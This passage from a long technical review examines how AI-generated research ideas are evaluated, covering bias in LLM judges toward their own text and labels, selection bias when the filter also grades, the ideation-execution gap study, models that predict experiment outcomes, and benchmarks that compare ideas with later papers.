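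GPT-4o and a Gemini model also gave the machine papers higher scores on the three topics they reviewed, so DeepSeek's preference for its own text can't fully explain the gap. Style is a more likely cause. When a model polished 40% of the text of human papers without changing the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, though some of that rise may be deserved if the polished text was clearer. Invented results may also have raised the machine papers' scores in the main comparison, since made-up results can be arbitrarily good.

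Human readers disagreed with the simulated reviewer. Li and colleagues took the 15 pairs of papers in which the reviewer had favored the machine paper most strongly and gave them to 13 people with graduate-level training in computer science, three of them co-authors of the study. These readers preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the machine paper 33.3% of the time. The reviewer was most likely to be wrong on these pairs, so the result is weak evidence about the other 85.

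### Telling the judge who wrote it

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the test. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from the same 200 prewritten sentences, 30 times. All ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made them.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when the researchers left out two judges that had given almost everything the same few scores.

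Individual judges may still be biased for or against their own model's text. A second analysis kept all ten judges and also found no significant self-preference on average, but large differences between judges. Żatuchin cites a similar result from Yang and colleagues, who tested 20 judges on pairs of equal quality. Eight favored their own model's text and nine favored the other model's. A pipeline's developers therefore need to test the specific judge they use.

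Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a selection was either their own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. A selection scored 0.43 points higher when the judge was told it was its own, whichever model had made it. For six judges, the "own" label raised scores above the unlabeled ones and the "other" label lowered them. For Claude Opus 4.7, only the "own" label changed scores, raising them, while for GPT-5.5, only the "other" label did, lowering them.

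The researchers repeated the test on 90 research proposals from the same ten models, using the review form from Si and colleagues' study and rewriting all the proposals in one style. On the ten-point scale, the "own" label raised novelty by 0.24 points, excitement by 0.21 and the overall score by 0.20, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12. These effects are small next to the 0.80-point novelty gap Si and colleagues found between machine and human ideas, but they could change the order of closely matched proposals. Real authorship made no significant difference. However, the researchers had paired proposals that scored similarly without labels, which would probably hide any preference already in those scores.

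Many pipelines inadvertently label work as the judge's own, for example by asking a model to review "your proposal". Hiding who wrote the work may not reduce self-preference, however. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked one another's medical answers, and revealing which model had written each answer slightly weakened self-preference, by 0.094 rank positions on average. Naming the model may matter less than identifying the work as the judge's own.

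### When the filter is also the grader

Our example pipeline uses a model judge to choose its best idea. If the same judge then grades that idea, the score will be too high even if the judge is unbiased.

Suppose each idea has a true quality, and the judge's score is this quality plus a random error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 scores is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55.

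True quality and error vary equally, so each is expected to contribute about 1.77, half of the winner's score. Choosing the top idea was still worthwhile because it is much better than the average idea, but its true quality is lower than its score.

Now suppose a second judge grades the winner, and its errors correlate at r with the first judge's. Its expected score is

1.77 + 1.77r = 1.77(1 + r)

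| Correlation between the judges' errors | Second judge's expected score | Winner's expected true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 2.66 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

Only a judge with independent errors gives the right score on average. Running the same judge again reduces only the errors that change from run to run.

This matters most when only one side of a comparison has been filtered. If the human ideas are unselected and of average quality, the machine's real lead is 1.77, but scoring with the judge that chose the machine's winner would give a lead of 3.55. A preference for machine writing would raise the lead further. If the second judge adds half a point to every machine idea, the measured lead becomes 1.77(1 + r) + 0.5, which is half a point too high even when r is 0.

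Different models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's output had failed, so a judge could be wrong only by marking a criterion as met. Agreement among judges from five model families had an alpha of 0.31 on the instruction benchmark and 0.15 on the code benchmark. Since the correct verdict was always the same, any agreement above chance must come from shared mistakes.

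Clarke and Dietz's reordered search results, described earlier, are a real example of a filter grading its own choices. The same problem can arise in pipelines that revise a draft until a model reviewer gives it a higher score. Ding and colleagues identified nine research systems that run in a closed loop, feeding results back into their next round of work. Only one had outside validation within the loop, and that system predates language-model agents.

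### Which remedies address which problem

| Remedy | Own text | Own family | Machine style | Filter as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from another family | Removes the preference | Removes the preference | Little effect | Helps if its errors differ from the filter's |
| Mixed panel | Dilutes the preference | Dilutes the preference | Little effect | Helps if the errors differ |
| Hidden authorship | Removes the effect of labels | Removes the effect of labels | No effect | No effect |
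| Blind human spot checks | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it | Can reveal it |

Using a judge from another model family is the simplest improvement, but a judge made by another company isn't necessarily independent. Pombal and colleagues cite evidence that judges also favor models trained on the judges' own output. The new judge may also favor machine writing as much as the old one, as GPT-4o and Gemini seemed to in the simulated peer review.

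A mixed panel limits how much any one judge can bias the score. If one of five judges adds 2 points to its own family's ideas, the panel's average rises by only 0.4. In Pombal and colleagues' code test, a majority vote of five models reduced the ratio for GPT-5's outputs from 20.2 to 4.2. On the instruction benchmark, the reductions were too small to rule out chance. Pombal and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to having several families on a panel, but their regressions don't support this. The regressions predict the average self-preference of the individual members rather than that of the panel, and on the instruction benchmark this average was slightly higher for panels with more families.

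Having a panel rescore the winner also corrects less of the selection bias than the panel's size suggests. If every judge's errors correlate at 0.5 with the filter's, the panel's expected score for the winner is 2.66 whether it has three members or thirty, because averaging doesn't remove the error the judges share with the filter. Using the panel as the filter can help more. If the filter averages four judges with independent errors instead of using one, the winner's expected score falls from 3.55 to 2.80 and its expected true quality rises from 1.77 to 2.24.

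Hiding authorship is easy, but the text itself may still affect judges' scores. Rewriting everything in one style goes further, and it reduced self-preference by a third to a half in Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Beyond the Surface* (2025), as cited by Żatuchin. Neither step helps with selection, because the filter's errors may concern the content of an idea.

Human spot checks can reveal all four problems if they cover more than the winning ideas. Suppose experts score three random samples blind, and the judge's scores are higher than theirs by 0.4 points on human ideas, 1.0 on unselected machine ideas and 2.0 on the pipeline's winners. Of the 2.0-point gap on the winners, 0.4 comes from the judge's general leniency, 0.6 from its extra leniency toward machine ideas and 1.0 from selection. Adding ideas from another model in the judge's family and from an unrelated model would show how much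 of the 0.6 is specific to the judge's own text, how much extends to its family and how much applies to machine writing in general.

Such a check needs a fair number of ideas, because experts' scores vary widely. The difference between the judge's score and an expert's might have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about the spread of novelty scores in Si and colleagues' study. With 50 ideas in each sample, the gap between two samples' averages would then have a standard error of 0.36. The extra 1.0 for winners would be clear, but the 0.6 for machine ideas could be chance. Experts' errors may also overlap with the judge's. Experts in Ideation Arena tended to prefer longer proposals, so if a filter rewards length, experts may overrate its winners too.

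## Carrying the ideas out

An experiment can expose errors that experts and model judges share, because its result doesn't depend on how well the proposal reads. But running one takes far more work than reviewing a proposal. Testing 43 ideas for *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) took researchers about 4,400 hours.

### From 43 proposals to 43 papers

The ideas came from Si and colleagues' blind comparison, which covered only research on prompting and used a 2024 model. The results may therefore not hold for current idea generators or other kinds of research.

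Each participant named the topics they wanted to work on and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or a machine had written it. Of the 43 people who finished, 19 carried out a human idea and 24 a machine idea. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as datasets and baselines, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know who or what had written the ideas, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

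| Quality | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after | Extra drop for machine ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four qualities, with p-values of 0.025 or less after correction for multiple tests. The machine ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human ones, but this difference wasn't significant on any quality when each idea counted once. The human lead becomes significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality if all 181 reviews are treated as independent, but that overstates the evidence because each project had four or five reviews. The study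 therefore shows that the machine ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas turned out better.

The drop is easier to detect mostly because it adds two differences together. On effectiveness, the machine ideas started 1.17 points ahead and finished 0.66 behind, so the drop is 1.83 points. Si, Hashimoto and Yang argue that it is easier to detect because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes differences in quality between ideas. That can't be the main reason, because the earlier scores hardly predicted the later ones. Pearson correlations between the two ranged from −0.32 to 0.21, and with so few ideas, none is distinguishable from zero.

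Before execution, many reviewers assumed that the proposed method would work. One wrote of an AI-generated idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After execution, that idea's overall score averaged 4.0, which counts as a rejection on the review form. Reviewers of the finished projects noticed missing baselines, unsuitable metrics and high running costs, which they had seldom mentioned when reading only the proposals.

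### Other explanations for the drop

The executors made an average of 3.1 changes to each machine idea and 2.9 to each human one, all to experimental details. But six machine ideas included evaluations by people, such as native speakers of several languages, and the executors replaced these with automatic scoring to save time and money. They did not do this to any human idea. For one of the six, the study with native speakers had been a major reason for its high excitement scores. Still, these replacements explain little of the machine ideas' average drop, which was slightly larger when all six were left out.

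Unequal effort is harder to rule out. People spent an average of 94 hours on a machine idea and 113 on a human one. But the people with machine ideas knew their topics slightly better, and reviewers gave both groups' code the same average score. Weak ideas could also explain the shorter hours, since a method that clearly fails leaves less to analyze. Dropouts add further uncertainty, since 66 people started and only 43 finished. One project ended because its idea was too vague, and the other 22 people left for personal reasons. If people were more likely to abandon weak machine ideas than weak human ones, the study understates the drop.

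*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of unusually high scores to fall on a second measurement. It comes from the same kind of luck that inflates a filter's score for its own winner. The ideas people carried out were chosen at random, but a random sample can still have unusually high or low scores. On novelty, the executed ideas were close to the averages in Si and colleagues' full study. On expected effectiveness, the executed machine ideas had scored 6.00, compared with 5.47 for all the ideas the agent selected, while the executed human ideas had scored 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all the human ideas.

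We can estimate how much this matters by measuring the drop from the full study's averages.

| Quality | Extra drop from the executed ideas' scores | Extra drop from the full study's averages |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Excitement | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Effectiveness | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 1.3 | 0.7 |

A lucky draw could therefore explain nearly half of the extra drop on effectiveness and overall quality, but almost none of it on novelty. This correction is too large if the executed machine ideas really were better than the agent's other picks, or if some came from the set the first author chose by hand.

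The rating scale also changed. Reviewers forecast effectiveness before execution and judged the actual results afterwards, when a 5 meant mixed results with very small gains. A stricter scale would lower both groups' scores and may explain why even the human ideas lost 0.63 points overall, but it wouldn't by itself make the machine ideas' scores fall further than the human ones. A scale that pushed all scores closer together could shrink the machine ideas' lead, but novelty scores were about as spread out after execution as before.

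None of these explanations accounts for the whole result, although the true gap may be smaller than the headline figures. Evidence about newer generators is less direct. In *IdeaTaste*, nobody carried out the newer models' proposals, but blind reviewers rated them 20 points below 2026 papers on expected success and only 4 points below on presentation. The reviewers marked 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so many probably guessed the source.

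### How well current models predict results

If models could predict results, a pipeline could save its experiments for the most promising ideas. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight past machine-learning competitions, with tasks such as predicting taxi fares. Three models proposed 288 changes to working solutions. Half were meant to improve the score, and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable. Each model then implemented its own changes and ran each one once.

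Bansal and colleagues gave five models the existing code, its score and the proposed change, including the edited code, and had them predict the new score. They excluded 19 ideas with failed runs or unusable predictions, then compared the remaining predictions with the outcomes.

| Predictor | R² | Direction correct | Expected share of the best idea's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 70% |
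| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 42% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 36% |

R² is the share of the variation in the outcomes that a straight-line fit to Opus's predictions explains. Here it equals the square of Pearson's r, so the predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with the outcomes.

The last column shows what that buys when a pipeline can run only one of many ideas. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, an idea whose prediction is z standard deviations above average has an expected outcome of

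r × z

standard deviations above average. Among 100 ideas, the highest prediction is about 2.51 standard deviations above average. With r at 0.70, the expected outcome of that idea is 1.76, while the best of the 100 would reach 2.51. The chosen idea therefore achieves 70% of the best idea's advantage over an average one, whereas a random choice achieves none on average. By a rough calculation, running the ten highest-ranked ideas and keeping the winner would raise the expected outcome to about 2.4. An R² of 0.49 is thus much more useful for drawing up a shortlist than for picking a single winner.

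Predictions might be less accurate in a pipeline, because all its ideas are meant to help. In the experiment, changes meant to improve the score did so about 67% of the time, while changes meant to worsen it still led to an improvement about 19% of the time. A predictor that could only tell which changes were meant to help would get the direction right in up to 74% of cases. The predictors didn't know which instruction had produced a change, but they may have recognized some of the harmful ones. The competitions are also public, so the models may have learned in training which methods won. Accuracy varied widely by task, with Opus's R² ranging from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

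All five models' predictions were somewhat too bold given their accuracy, although Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. They base this on gaps like Opus's average prediction of about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual improvement was 2. Any sensible forecaster with incomplete information would show such a gap, because it would make cautious predictions. If a forecaster's predictions were right on average at every level, the slope of its predictions against outcomes would equal its R². Opus's slope was 0.61, above its R² of 0.49, and the other four models' slopes also exceeded their R².

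The three models that proposed ideas did not predict better results for their own ideas than the other predictors did. The average difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from −0.06 to 0.08.

### Models trained to pick the winner

Other researchers train models on past results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods, with each pair compared in a single paper on at least three benchmarks. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict which method won on more benchmarks, and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. Each test pair included at least one method published after the model's training data ended.

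*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model small enough to run on one processor, to predict which of two ideas from public leaderboards would do better on a single benchmark.

| Trained model | Test | Accuracy | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (Wen and colleagues) | 1,585 pairs from papers | 77.0% | 51.4% for GPT-4.1 without training |
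| GPT-4.1 (Wen and colleagues) | 45 pairs in language research | 64.4% | 48.9% for a vote of five experts |
| GPT-4.1 (Wen and colleagues) | 33 pairs with an unpublished idea | 63.6% | None |
| Qwen3-8B (Mule and colleagues) | 869 pairs from leaderboards | 77.1% | 61.1% for GPT-5 without training |
| Qwen3-8B (Mule and colleagues) | 705 pairs from other fields | 45.7% | 46.0% for GPT-5 without training |

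Both teams showed the models each pair in both orders and counted a verdict as wrong if it changed. A model that guessed afresh each time would score 25%, not 50%. The untrained models' score of 51% could therefore reflect some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than random guessing. For example, a model that answers consistently on 70% of pairs and is right on three-quarters of those would score about 52%. Some of the gain from training may come from learning to answer consistently.

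The comparison with experts is suggestive but small. The trained model got 29 of the 45 pairs right, and the experts' majority vote got 22. Each expert spent about nine minutes on a pair. Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results would have given 27 correct answers, close to the model's total.

The 33 unpublished pairs are more relevant to pipelines because they came from the execution study, where half the ideas were machine-generated. Each pair consisted of a new idea and its baseline. The model was right on 21 pairs, and random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time. If the baseline usually won, always picking the baseline might do as well as the model.

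Mule and colleagues' results show that a forecaster can depend heavily on familiar data. Their training and test pairs came from the same leaderboards and years, although no idea appeared in both. On newer papers from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular prediction, the trained model no longer outperformed GPT-5. Several of their models also favored newer methods on the easiest pairs. One model's explanations referred to an idea as "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. Favoring newer methods works well on leaderboards, where scores tend to rise over time, but it can't help a pipeline choose between two ideas it generated on the same day.

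Records of past experiments can help a model predict results without any training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to rank changes to the training or running of AI models. Adding results from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the average Spearman correlation between its rankings and real outcomes from 0.51 to 0.77. In one setting, the weakest of 13 models, when given the records, slightly outperformed the strongest model without them.

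A pipeline can also run small trials first. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two candidate solutions to machine-learning tasks. Three models were right 65% to 67% of the time from reading alone, but an agent that could spend five minutes on pilot experiments was right 78.5% of the time. Allowing four hours raised this only to 84%.

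They then used a smaller model to choose among 15 candidates at each step of a research agent's work. On a scale where 1 is the best published result, the agent's final score rose from 0.684 with random choices to 0.711 with choices based on reading and 0.729 with pilots. Both improvements were only just statistically significant. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score gave 0.748, ignoring the extra computing time, so pilots achieved about 70% of the gain over random choices that came from running everything.

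### What execution can't separate from the idea

A good idea can fail because someone implements it badly. In the execution study, random assignment spread skilled and unskilled people across both kinds of idea, which makes the comparison between groups fairer. But only one person carried out each idea, so a project's low score could be due to either the idea or the person.

Repeating the work would help separate the two. Suppose idea quality has a standard deviation of sᵢ, and differences in execution add independent variation with a standard deviation of sₑ. If k people carry out the same idea, the correlation between their average result and the idea's quality is

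√[sᵢ² / (sᵢ² + sₑ²/k)]

If the two standard deviations are equal, one attempt gives a correlation of 0.71 and four attempts give 0.89. Four attempts at each of the 43 ideas would have taken about 17,600 hours.

Machines can repeat the work more cheaply, and how much the implementer matters seems to depend on the task. Bansal and colleagues had Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas, all of them single, precisely described changes to small programs. In 58 of the 66 pairs, the results differed by no more than a quarter of a standard deviation. The implementer mattered more for the harder projects in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 successfully ran 84% of its own ideas for a reinforcement-learning task, but GPT-5 ran only 42% of the same ideas. A pipeline that scored failed runs as bad ideas would have judged this set very differently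 depending on which model wrote the code.

Even when code runs successfully, its score can mislead if the pipeline keeps only the best program. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) fixed the description of each idea, had agents write several independent programs for it, and compared the selected program with fresh implementations of the same idea. Across 31 classification tasks, the selected programs scored higher by the equivalent of about 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, so part of a winning score came from the particular program rather than the idea. The effect is uncertain, because in one analysis it almost disappeared when they removed a single task. It matters most for small improvements, since 0.4 points could be the whole margin over a baseline.

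Some researchers score ideas and execution separately. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) found that AI-generated economics research trailed human research by 2.23 standard deviations on idea quality and 0.90 on execution. Blind reviewers of research ideas about prompting had initially preferred the AI-generated ones, so results from one field may not carry over to another.

The compute budget also limits what a result can show. An idea that fails in a 15-minute run might succeed with more data or a larger model, and one that succeeds might stop helping at a larger scale. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that its agent couldn't carry out many promising ideas and that the study didn't test whether the successful ones would work at larger scales or on other datasets.

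Finally, some ideas aren't meant to beat a baseline. Suppose our three-language warning catches no more errors than existing methods, but the experiment shows that models make the same mistakes in every language. That finding could change how researchers think about errors, but a method mostly on par with its baselines gets a 3 out of 10 for effectiveness on the execution study's form. Reviewers could still reward the finding in their scores for excitement and overall quality. A pipeline that ranks ideas only by benchmark gain would discard the idea, and it couldn't score a proposal for a new dataset or research question.

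## Comparing ideas with papers published later

Testing an idea by experiment can take weeks. As a faster test, evaluators let a system read only papers from before a certain date, collect its ideas, and check whether later papers contain similar ones. Some versions of this test give an idea more credit if the matching paper has many citations or appeared at a leading conference.

### How HindSight scores an idea

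In *HINDSIGHT*, Jiang (2026) used this design to score 200 ideas on ten machine-learning topics, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. For half the ideas, a simplified version of ResearchAgent gave the model a starting paper and retrieved related work from before June 2023. For the other half, the model received only a topic name and a request for an idea.

The ideas could match any of 27,589 papers from June 2023 to December 2025. Scoring takes four steps:

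1. SPECTER2, a model trained on which papers cite which, turns each idea's problem and method into a vector. It does the same for each paper's title and abstract.
2. A program finds the 20 papers most similar to the idea.
3. It keeps those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.96.
4. It calculates an impact score for each remaining paper and gives the idea the highest one, or 0 if no paper remains.

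The impact score is

h = 0.6c + 0.4v

Here, c is the paper's citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper in the pool gets 0 and the most-cited gets 1. The value of v is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise.

A model judge, Qwen3-32B, also scored every idea from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Ideas with retrieval | Ideas from a topic name |
|---|---|---|
| Share with at least one match | 81% | 42% |
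| Average number of matches | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| Mean HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Median HindSight score | 0.403 | 0 |
| Judge: overall quality | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge: novelty | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge: expected impact | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge: feasibility | 7.68 | 7.09 |

Retrieval raised the mean HindSight score from 0.119 to 0.297, or 2.5 times, mostly because the share of ideas that matched a later paper rose from 42% to 81%. Among ideas with a match, the average score was 0.37 with retrieval (0.297/0.81) and 0.28 without it (0.119/0.42).

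Citations hardly affected the typical score. The median of 0.403 is almost certainly the 0.4 conference bonus plus 0.003 for citations, which corresponds to a c of 0.005. A few heavily cited papers can make c tiny for all the others. If the most-cited paper had 10,000 citations, a paper with 1,000 citations outside the seven conferences would score about 0.06, while a conference paper with no citations would score 0.4.

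Using the highest score also favors ideas in crowded areas. If one matching paper in five appeared at a leading conference, an idea with one match would have a 20% chance of the bonus, while an idea with nine independent matches would have an 87% chance.

It is also unclear how often a match contains the same idea. SPECTER2 gives most AI papers similarities between 0.91 and 0.98, and Jiang chose 0.96 as the threshold partly because it separated the two systems well. The retrieval system also led at other thresholds, but its advantage ranged from 1.1 times at 0.93 to 3.8 times at 0.965. Jiang acknowledges that SPECTER2 captures topic-level similarity. An idea based on a starting paper might match later papers that cite that paper, even if they propose something else.

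### Why the model judge disagreed

The judge's overall quality scores did not differ significantly between the two sets, but its novelty scores were higher for the ideas generated without retrieval. Among the retrieval system's ideas, HindSight scores correlated negatively with the judge's novelty scores (−0.29) and positively with its feasibility scores (0.25). Jiang concludes that models overrate ideas that sound novel but never materialize.

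This could be true, but a perfect judge of novelty might produce the same negative correlation. Most papers build closely on earlier work, so an idea unlike earlier work will probably be unlike most later papers too. The correlation is also weak and accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ranks.

Jiang classes 26 of the retrieval system's 100 ideas as "overhyped", meaning that the judge liked them but they scored zero. But only 19 of the 100 ideas matched no later paper, so at least seven of the overhyped ideas must have matched one.

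### A safety margin that lets answers in

For a fair test, the model's training data must end before the first answer paper becomes public. HindSight's answer papers begin in June 2023, but Llama's training data runs to December 2023. Jiang describes these six months as a safety margin against leaks, but the model may have been trained on some of the answer papers published in that time. Restricting the literature search to papers from before June doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

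The paper's main example of success is an idea for controlling image generation that matched IP-Adapter, a method with 1,397 citations. But IP-Adapter appeared in August 2023, so Llama's training data could have included it. The match therefore can't count as evidence that the model anticipated later research, though it doesn't prove that the idea came from the training data.

The scoring makes this worse. Papers old enough to be in Llama's training data tend to be worth more than those from 2025, because they have had more time to collect citations and get into conferences. Contamination doesn't easily explain the retrieval system's lead, since both sets of ideas came from the same model, although a relevant starting paper could have helped the model recall the papers that followed. Jiang could reduce the problem by rescoring the ideas against only papers from 2024 onward, which would still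 leave two years of papers for comparison.

### Recovering one known paper

Other benchmarks test whether a system can arrive at the idea in one particular published paper, the *target*. This is harder than matching any of 27,589 papers, but these benchmarks give the system more help.

Guo, Shariatmadari and colleagues (2024), in *IdeaBench*, gave models the abstracts of papers cited by each of 2,374 biomedical targets. The models wrote three ideas per target, and GPT-4o rated how much the idea closest to the target overlapped with it, from 1 to 10. GPT-4o also ranked the three ideas together with the target's own. If the target comes in at rank r among n generated ideas, the *Insight Score* is the average of

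(r − 1)/n

The Insight Score is 2/3 when the target ranks third, behind two of three generated ideas. GPT-4o's ideas scored 0.77 for novelty and 0.17 for feasibility when it was given all the references. The score doesn't measure whether a generated idea recovers the target, because an idea can outrank the target without resembling it.

A paper's reference list can reveal much of its idea, because the authors chose the references to suit that idea. For example, a list that combines papers on multilingual prompting with papers on error detection points towards our three-language warning. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, the overlap between GPT-4o Mini's ideas and the target rose from 2.6 when the model was given one reference to 6.3 when it was given all of them.

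For each of 3,495 target papers, *AI Idea Bench 2025* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supplied a summary of the topic and five papers that had inspired the target. One target's topic was "a conversational music recommendation system for videos", which is most of the idea.

One of their tests gives a model judge four options, the target and three other papers, and asks which one a generated idea matches. A system passes if either of its two ideas leads the judge to the target. If the judge guessed independently for each idea, a system would pass 1 − (3/4)², or 44%, of the time. The four systems tested passed 51% to 61% of the time on motivation, but the three that also wrote experiment plans passed only 38% to 46% of the time on the plans. The wrong options included papers that the systems had read, which may have made passing harder than the 44% figure implies. Even so, the results for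 experiment plans provide little evidence that the systems recovered the targets' methods.

*Reconstruction* (Chen, Fei and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 643 papers from a machine-learning conference and five *Nature* journals. For each paper, a model read the paper's earlier references without being told its topic, then wrote five hypotheses. Other models decided whether each hypothesis matched the paper. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, had an average match rate of 13.3%. When four models reviewed one another's hypotheses and a tournament chose five winners, the average rose to 36.0%.

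Some of this rise could come from repetition. The tournament chose each of the five winners separately, so it could have picked several versions of the same correct idea, and each version would add to the share of hypotheses that match. A single model, however, had to make its five hypotheses distinct.

Chen and colleagues handled dates more carefully than the other benchmarks. They separated what the prompt reveals from what a model may remember, and repeated the analysis on 236 papers that first became public after every model's stated knowledge cutoff. The combined system still averaged 31.1%, and its advantage over the best single model stayed at 2.4 times. Memory is therefore unlikely to explain most of its success. Memory is harder to rule out in IdeaBench because it selected papers published in 2024, some of which may have appeared as preprints before the models' knowledge cutoffs.

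### Measuring how much help a model needs

If reference lists and topics give away part of an idea, a fair score should account for how much they reveal. Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, measure this help in bits. The model under test asks multiple-choice questions and assigns a probability to each possible answer. A second model, the guide, has read a summary of the target paper and picks the best answer. If the model under test gave that answer a probability of p, it pays

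cost = −log₂ p

An answer with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and an answer with a probability of 1/8 costs three. Suppose the target is our three-language warning:

| Question | Guide's answer | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the paper about? | Errors by language models | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| What reveals an error? | Disagreement among answers | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| How do the prompts differ? | They use different languages | 1/16 | 4 bits |

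The total is nine bits. Without the guide, a model that picked answers at random according to its own probabilities would make the same three choices once in 4 × 8 × 16, or 512, attempts. Since 512 is 2⁹, a total of K bits corresponds to a probability of 2⁻ᴷ. Other questions could lead to the same idea, so the chance of reaching it unaided is at least this high. A further judge must accept the final idea. If it accepts the idea in two of three evaluations, the total rises by 0.58 bits and the minimum chance falls to one in 768.

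Wen and colleagues tested models on 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. When the final idea had to include the target paper's central mechanism, the median was 69.9 bits for Claude Fable 5.1, 70.4 for Claude Opus 5, 71.6 for GPT-6 Astra and 102.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.3. Combining the first three models reduced the median to 55.8 bits.

If a model needs 70 bits of help to arrive at a paper's idea, its guaranteed success rate without help is only about one in 10²¹ attempts. That doesn't mean the models have poor ideas, because the rate is for guessing one particular paper among a huge number of possible ones. A researcher trying to guess the same paper might also need a lot of help, but the study didn't test people.

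The number of bits also depends on how the model requests hints. On average, Opus 5 used about 15 of its 72 bits to identify the field and type of contribution, and 44 on keywords. It could also use bits to get the first two letters of a missing phrase, so some of the total may reflect vocabulary rather than understanding. Better-chosen requests would lower the total without changing the model's knowledge. The medians are still useful for comparing models under the same procedure. Two runs of Opus 5 on a separate set of 40 papers had medians of 45.0 and 46.4 bits under a looser standard, although the totals for individual papers varied considerably.

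Wen and colleagues also checked for contamination without relying only on stated cutoffs. They gave Opus 5 the titles of 849 papers, asked it to describe each one, and had another model score its answers from 0 to 100. The monthly average fell from 87.9 for papers from November 2025 to 52.6 for December. For the main test, they removed any paper on which any audited model scored 80 or more. This check can't rule out contamination, because a model might have learned an idea in training without linking it to the paper's title. But running the same check on Llama could show which of HindSight's 2023 matches were already in its training data.

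### Predicted citations as a score

A new idea has no citations, so some researchers have a model predict them. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge called SciJudge on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. SciJudge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers and predicts which has more citations. The most accurate version was right on 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4, which did not have this training. On pairs from 2025, later than its training papers, the same version of SciJudge was right 83.1% of the time. The training pairs had clear differences in citations, so accuracy would probably be lower on pairs with similar citation counts.

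*Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2026) used SciJudge to score research proposals. The paper's agent, AI Night-Scientist, received only the title of a US National Science Foundation grant. SciJudge compared the agent's proposal with one that GPT-5.1 had reconstructed from the grant's abstract, its final report and papers that probably resulted from the grant. The larger version of the agent won 33.2% of comparisons, while the same size of model without the agent's training won 1.2%.

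This is a large improvement, though the agent still lost two-thirds of the time. The reconstructed proposals benefited from hindsight, because GPT-5.1 had information about how the projects turned out. SciJudge also had to treat them as older than the agent's, which could favor them because older work has had longer to collect citations. SciJudge was trained on finished papers, so its 82.7% accuracy may not carry over to multi-year proposals.

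Kargupta and colleagues had two researchers judge a sample of 33 pairs. The researchers agreed about likely impact on 12 of the 15 pairs that both judged. SciJudge's choices matched 46 of their 60 usable choices, or 76.7%. The uncertainty range is about 65% to 86% if the choices were independent.

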